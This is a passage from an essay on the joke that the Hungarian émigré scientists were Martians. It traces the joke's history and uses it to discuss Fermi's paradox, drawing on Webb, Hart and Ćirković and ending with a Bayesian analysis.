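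Then opportunities at home shrank. In 1919 Béla Kun led a communist government for 133 days, and a right-wing terror followed. Kun and most of his commissars were Jewish, and antisemitism became much more open. In 1920 parliament passed the numerus clausus law, which limited Jews' share of university admissions to their share of the population. In *Antisemitic Arithmetic*, Miller and Szapor call it the first antisemitic legislation in Europe after the First World War. Sutin (2002) writes in *Numerus Clausus Led to Hungarian Exodus in 1920s* that the Jewish share of students fell from about 30 percent before the war to 5 percent. Another letter under the same heading in Physics Today adds that Jews could get hardly any government or university posts, and that right-wing students often kept Jewish classmates out of lectures.

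The quota affected the five less directly than it did many others. Von Kármán had gone to Germany years before the war, and Szilard left Hungary in 1919, before parliament passed the law. Wigner took courses at the technical university in Budapest, and von Neumann earned a doctorate from the city's other university. Sutin, disagreeing with Bethe and another writer, counts Teller, who left in 1926, among those forced out. Teller's father put it more broadly, telling him, "Hungary has no place for you." Even with a degree, a young Jewish scientist had little prospect of a career there.

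Wigner thought the upheaval had changed world history. He told a young Israeli physicist, who recalls the conversation in Mosaic's *The Jewish Nucleus of the Second World War's Atomic Drama* (2021), that the United States owed its success with nuclear weapons to Béla Kun. Without Kun's revolution and the pogroms that followed, he said, Hungarian Jews would not have come to America and persuaded Einstein to sign the letter to Roosevelt. This account leaves out Germany, where all five had built careers before the Nazis drove them out. Hargittai considers those years the turning point in their lives. Szilard, Wigner and von Neumann attended the physics colloquia in Berlin, and Teller joined Werner Heisenberg's group in Leipzig, so they were working among the leaders of their science. But these men were already very talented when they left Hungary, so emigration and Germany can only explain what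 they did with their talent.

Marx attributed the talent itself to political upheaval. He argued that young people who hear a different final truth every month learn to think critically and to trust facts more than axioms. Hungary went through its revolutions and counter-revolutions within about a year, when several of the Martians were teenagers. Marx saw the same pattern in Athens during the Persian invasions, citing Aristotle, and in England at the time of the Spanish Armada, citing Newton.

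These examples don't work because Aristotle was born almost a century after the Persian invasions, and Newton more than fifty years after the Armada. The thesis also doesn't fit von Kármán, who was a teenager in the 1890s, during the long peace that Hargittai considers so good for talent. Marx acknowledged that upheaval was also common in much of Central Europe. He may have emphasized it partly because of when he began writing. Hargittai says that Marx avoided the subject of Hungarian anti-Semitism because Hungary was still under communist rule, though Marx does discuss the quota in the later essay.

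A narrower form of his idea is more convincing. Von Neumann spoke of a "feeling of extreme insecurity" and the need to produce something unusual or face extinction. Nicholas Kurti, a physicist who had also attended the Minta, told Marx in 1990 that he did not think the Hungarians were much more talented than other students in the West, "but we knew that we could not go back". On this view, they worked harder because they had no safe career to return to. But many other emigrants must have felt the same pressure, and most of them never became famous. Kelemen (2019) studied the "numerus clausus exiles", the Jewish students who left Hungary because of the quota. Comparing the few who became famous with the rest of that generation would test the explanation better than adding more great cities to Marx's list.

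## What use is the joke in discussions of Fermi's question?

Writers on the Fermi paradox still tell the joke, though they know the Hungarians were not Martians. The physicist Stephen Webb gives it the most prominent place. His *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?* collects fifty answers to Fermi's question in its first edition (2002) and seventy-five in its second (2015), and the joke comes first in both.

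### Solution 1

Webb sorts the answers into three classes. In the first, aliens are here or have been. In the second, they exist but we have yet to see or hear from them, perhaps because the stars are too far apart or because everyone is listening and no one is transmitting. In the third, they don't exist, because some step on the way to a technological species, such as the origin of life, hardly ever happens. The 2015 edition puts ten solutions in the first class, forty in the second and twenty-four in the third, and the seventy-fifth solution is Webb's own.

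Webb (2015) puts the joke first in *They Are (or Were) Here*, his chapter on the idea that aliens have reached us. He calls this idea "the simplest resolution" of the paradox and thinks it is by far the most popular with the general public. The joke is the barest example, since its aliens need only an accent, not spacecraft or ruins. Webb also starts with it because, he says, Fermi would surely have known the joke before he asked his question. If Morrison's dates are right, Fermi could have known the Martian story by then but not the Hungarian reply, and Webb treats the two as one joke.

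Webb's account of who invented the joke seems to have changed between editions. The publisher's description of the 2002 book, in the library catalogue WorldCat, credits the answer to Szilard. A reader who reviewed the fifty-solution edition on LibraryThing's *Stephen Webb* page also says it starts with "Leo Szilard's joke answer". Neither is Webb's own text. In the 2015 edition, Webb says Morrison invented the Martian story and quotes the reply as something people at Los Alamos used to say, without naming Szilard as the speaker. By then he could cite Morrison's letter, which he considers the more likely account.

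He doesn't follow the letter closely, though. He takes the invasion plan from it but adds McPhee's three giveaway traits, including the wanderlust of the "Hungarian gypsy", which Morrison had called a false note. In an endnote he says McPhee attributed the theory to Szilard, but the passage the SETI League quotes names Szilard only as one of the Martians.

Webb refutes the theory as if it were serious. He quickly dismisses wanderlust and language, then uses von Neumann as the test case for intelligence. Von Neumann routinely beat Fermi at mental calculation, and he drank heavily at Princeton parties with no apparent effect on his mind. He had so many car accidents at one junction that people called it "von Neumann Corner", yet he always walked away unhurt. But he apparently thought that computers would always be huge, and useful only for building thermonuclear bombs and controlling the weather,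 and Webb concludes that a real Martian would surely have known better.

Solution 2, which Webb added for the 2015 edition, is "They Are Here and They Call Themselves Politicians". It covers people who make this claim seriously. David Icke, a former footballer and sports presenter, says that lizard-like aliens project their identities onto British and American politicians. Paul Hellyer, a former Canadian defence minister, testified in 2013 that two members of President Obama's administration were aliens. Webb calls these ideas crackpot, but includes them partly because so many people accept them. He suspects that more people accept them than anything else in the book except alien UFOs.

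The joke prepares the reader for this. Someone who has laughed at the case for von Neumann's being a Martian has already seen what is wrong with the case against a cabinet minister. Both cases start from an odd trait in a prominent person and supply a story to explain it. Webb and his host pass over the whole subject quickly in *Stephen Webb on Where Are the Aliens?*, an interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. The host proposes to treat the chance of recent alien visits as zero, and Webb replies that such visits are probably the most widely accepted answer to the paradox but that science doesn't go by votes.

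### Denying the observation

The paradox is the conflict between the expectation that aliens should be here by now and the observation that they are not. According to Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, colonizing the Galaxy would take between one million and a hundred million years, far less than the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years. Most answers weaken the expectation. Gray writes that if you assume interstellar travel and colonization, the simplest answer to Fermi is Hart's, that aliens don't exist. Webb's "simplest resolution" is the opposite, that aliens are here. Each is simple because it completely rejects either the expectation or the observation and leaves the other alone.

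Szilard gives up the observation that no aliens are here. Webb tells another joke, in which an engineer spots a hundred-dollar bill on the pavement. The economist walking with him doesn't look down, because he reasons that someone would already have picked up any money there. Webb aims the joke at people who settle the question of aliens by theory without searching for any. It applies equally to Szilard, who identifies his colleagues as aliens because his theory requires that aliens have arrived, much as the economist ignores a banknote because his theory rules it out.

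In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) builds his whole argument on an observation he calls Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He then considers four kinds of explanation that would still allow aliens to exist: space travel may be infeasible, aliens may have chosen not to come, they may not have had time, or they may have visited although "we do not observe them here at present".

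The joke belongs with claims about UFOs, because its Martians are still here. It sounds like a case of the last kind, since the Martians came and nobody observes them as Martians, but the visitors Hart takes seriously there have gone home, whether they came in the past 5,000 years or 50 million years ago. He treats the idea that aliens are still here, in UFOs, as "not really an explanation of Fact A, but rather a denial of it". He gives no reasons for rejecting it, because very few astronomers believed it.

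Szilard's answer shows that Fact A goes beyond what people have observed, which is only that nobody on Earth has turned out to be an alien. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes Hart's fact as our observing no intelligent beings here from elsewhere. That there are none is an inference. It is very safe for Hungarians but less safe for small machines elsewhere in the Solar System, whose absence Ćirković calls "still an act of faith" given how much space there is to search. Webb notes that for some serious scientists there is no paradox until we have looked properly. In the early 1980s Robert Freitas looked for probes at the Lagrange points, where a small object can keep its position relative to two larger bodies. Like Szilard's answer, his search allowed that something alien could already be here unrecognized, but a telescope can test for probes.

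Even if the Martians had come, they would not do much to answer Fermi's question, because they came so late. Hart calculated that a species spreading at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in well under two million years, pauses included. The Galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, which is 5,000 periods of two million years. Visitors who first arrived in the last 5,000 years would have come in the final four-hundredth of the latest period, and Hart asked why none had come earlier. The same question applies to *Yankee*'s Martians, who crash-landed well over a thousand years ago.

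Fermi also asked where everybody is, and the joke accounts for only one shipload in Hungary. It doesn't explain where the rest of the Galaxy's inhabitants are, or why we see no signals or great engineering works among the stars, which later writers have added to the puzzle. The Martians could even ask Fermi's question themselves, since they come from the next planet out and may never have met anyone from another star.

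Ćirković calls answers that deny the observation "solipsist", because they attribute the aliens' apparent absence more to our observations and their limits than to what is really out there. He lists several, roughly from least to most viable, starting with alien UFOs. The more viable ones include the planetarium hypothesis, in which an advanced civilization has faked the sky we see, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we live in a computer simulation, whose makers may have left the aliens out.

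The idea behind Crick's *Life Itself*, that aliens seeded the Earth with microbes, falls between these and the UFOs. He and Orgel had proposed it in 1973, partly tongue in cheek. If Crick was right, everyone on Earth would be of alien descent, not only the Hungarians in Szilard's joke. Ćirković doubts that anyone could ever test whether the seeding was deliberate.

Ćirković and Webb also put the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, in the same class as aliens among us. In Hart's summary, an advanced civilization has set the Earth aside as a kind of wildlife preserve, so the aliens watch us and keep out. Hart therefore counts it among the explanations in which they have chosen not to come. This seems the better place for it, because aliens who stay away from Earth leave Fact A true. The Martians of the joke would make it false, since they live here and design reactors.

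According to Sobkowicz (2012), in *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?*, Ball also considered weaker versions in which a few alien scientists study us inconspicuously, meddle now and then, or run the whole Earth as an experiment. Morrison's spies resemble the inconspicuous scientists, except for the plan to invade.

The zoo hypothesis and the Martian joke have different weaknesses. The zoo hypothesis works only if every civilization that could reach us leaves us alone indefinitely. Hart rejected all explanations based on alien motives for this reason, since a motive that holds for one species in one era need not hold for others. He added that nobody had suggested a way to test the zoo hypothesis. The joke requires only the Hungarians to keep a secret, and it is far easier to test because they have parents, doctors and children. Hungarians have been having children with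 their neighbours for centuries, which would be impossible if the two had evolved separately on different planets.

### What could a cluster of geniuses prove?

Part of the joke's charm is that, like Fermi's remark about the trash cans, it offers one absurd cause for two puzzles. Here the puzzles are the missing aliens and the brilliant Hungarians. So it is fair to ask how far the Hungarians' brilliance could count as evidence that aliens are here.

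Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives the answer. Take the odds you would have given before seeing the evidence, and multiply them by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The numbers that follow are all invented. Suppose that before hearing of Budapest you put the odds that Martians live secretly on Earth at 1 to a billion. Suppose also that a cluster like von Neumann and his friends is 10,000 times likelier if they do. Then:

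1/1,000,000,000 × 10,000 = 1/100,000

The evidence has greatly improved the odds, but they are still only 1 to 100,000. For the odds to be even, the cluster would have to be a billion times more likely with Martians than without them.

Even 10,000 is generous, given how much the families, the schools and the competitions of Budapest can explain. There is a further problem, which is that nobody predicted Budapest. People noticed the cluster first and then thought of Martians, and they could have done the same with Webb's pupils from the Bronx. Say that there were 5,000 combinations of city, generation and profession in which a similar cluster would have started a similar joke. The odds of 1 to a billion were for Martians anywhere on Earth. With nothing beforehand to favour one combination over another, Budapest's share of them is 1 to 5 trillion:

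1/5,000,000,000,000 × 10,000 = 1/500,000,000

That is only twice as good as the odds before anyone had mentioned a Hungarian.

The case for Martians would be even weaker if they hid perfectly. If they behaved exactly as humans would, everything we see would be just as likely with them as without them. The multiplier would be 1, and no observation could change the odds from 1 to a billion. Ćirković has a similar complaint about most solipsist answers, which he considers either untestable in principle or testable only over immense stretches of time and space.

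McPhee's Martians escape this because they hide imperfectly and three traits give them away. But anyone who counts those traits as evidence that they are Martians must also accept evidence that they aren't. If von Neumann's mental arithmetic makes him more likely to be a Martian, his bad forecast about computers makes him less likely to be one. A believer could reply that the forecast was part of the disguise. Webb's refutation would then fail, but so would the argument from the arithmetic, because a Martian that careful would also have made mistakes in arithmetic.

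### Openings, labels and arguments

Outside Webb's book, the joke mostly serves as an opening, often to a subject other than Fermi's question. Marx used it to open a history of Hungarian science. Shalizi (1997), in *John von Neumann*, uses it to introduce a man "so bright it's hard to believe they were human", and says only that Szilard "is supposed to have answered" Fermi. Centauri Dreams' *Going Interstellar via Budapest* (2024) uses it as local colour, recalling the writer's jokes with a Hungarian friend about the Hungarians' origins. It adds a story about a Princeton professor who exclaimed "Not another one!" on learning that Kemeny was Hungarian too.

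A more recent example is about the paradox itself. In January 2026 the host of Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar exploration, introduced an essay by Eduardo Carmona, who teaches film and digital media. The host wrote that his favorite answer to Fermi was Szilard's: "They are among us, and we call them Hungarians." He promised to look into the joke's origins another time and turned to Carmona's serious proposal.

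His wording differs from Marx's, and the difference affects the logic. Aliens who "call themselves" Hungarians are deceiving us, but if "we call them" Hungarians, the mistake is ours and they may not be hiding. The second case is closer to what Ćirković means by "solipsist".

The essay, Carmona's *Cellular Cosmic Isolation* (2026), shares only Fermi's question with the joke. Carmona accepts that we see no other civilizations and argues that we should expect to see fewer. He supposes that between 10 and 20 percent of habitable worlds have both continents and oceans, and that the same share have long-lasting plate tectonics, so 1 to 4 percent meet both conditions. He also supposes that others could detect each civilization for perhaps 50 to 200 years, so two civilizations would rarely be detectable at the same time. The figures are guesses, but he says that one unambiguous, repeatable signal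 would refute his claim that the detectable phase is short.

The joke also works as a label. The publisher's description of Webb's 2002 edition explains the class of aliens "already here among us" by naming its two extremes, Szilard's Hungarians and the people who believe that aliens built Stonehenge. A reader gets the idea at once, though the label doesn't distinguish the joke from the sincere belief.

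Others have defended the idea that aliens live among us. Sobkowicz, whose paper is dated 1 April, argues that a million-year-old civilization would have run out of science to discover and would be interested mainly in itself. Hardly anyone would leave, and those who did would be misfits by the standards of home, which would explain the strange behaviour in reports of alien encounters. These visitors are much less impressive than Morrison's, whose alien origin is supposed to explain their genius.

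Lane (2025), in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, argues seriously that an extraterrestrial origin for some unidentified phenomena in the sky deserves consideration alongside other explanations when the evidence warrants it. He considers a hypothesis rational if it doesn't contradict well-established facts or theories, isn't highly improbable for other reasons, and explains evidence that nothing else explains. The theory that the Hungarians came from Mars doesn't meet these conditions. Mars has no civilization that could have sent them, the theory would be highly improbable even if it did, and the history of Budapest already explains much of their talent.
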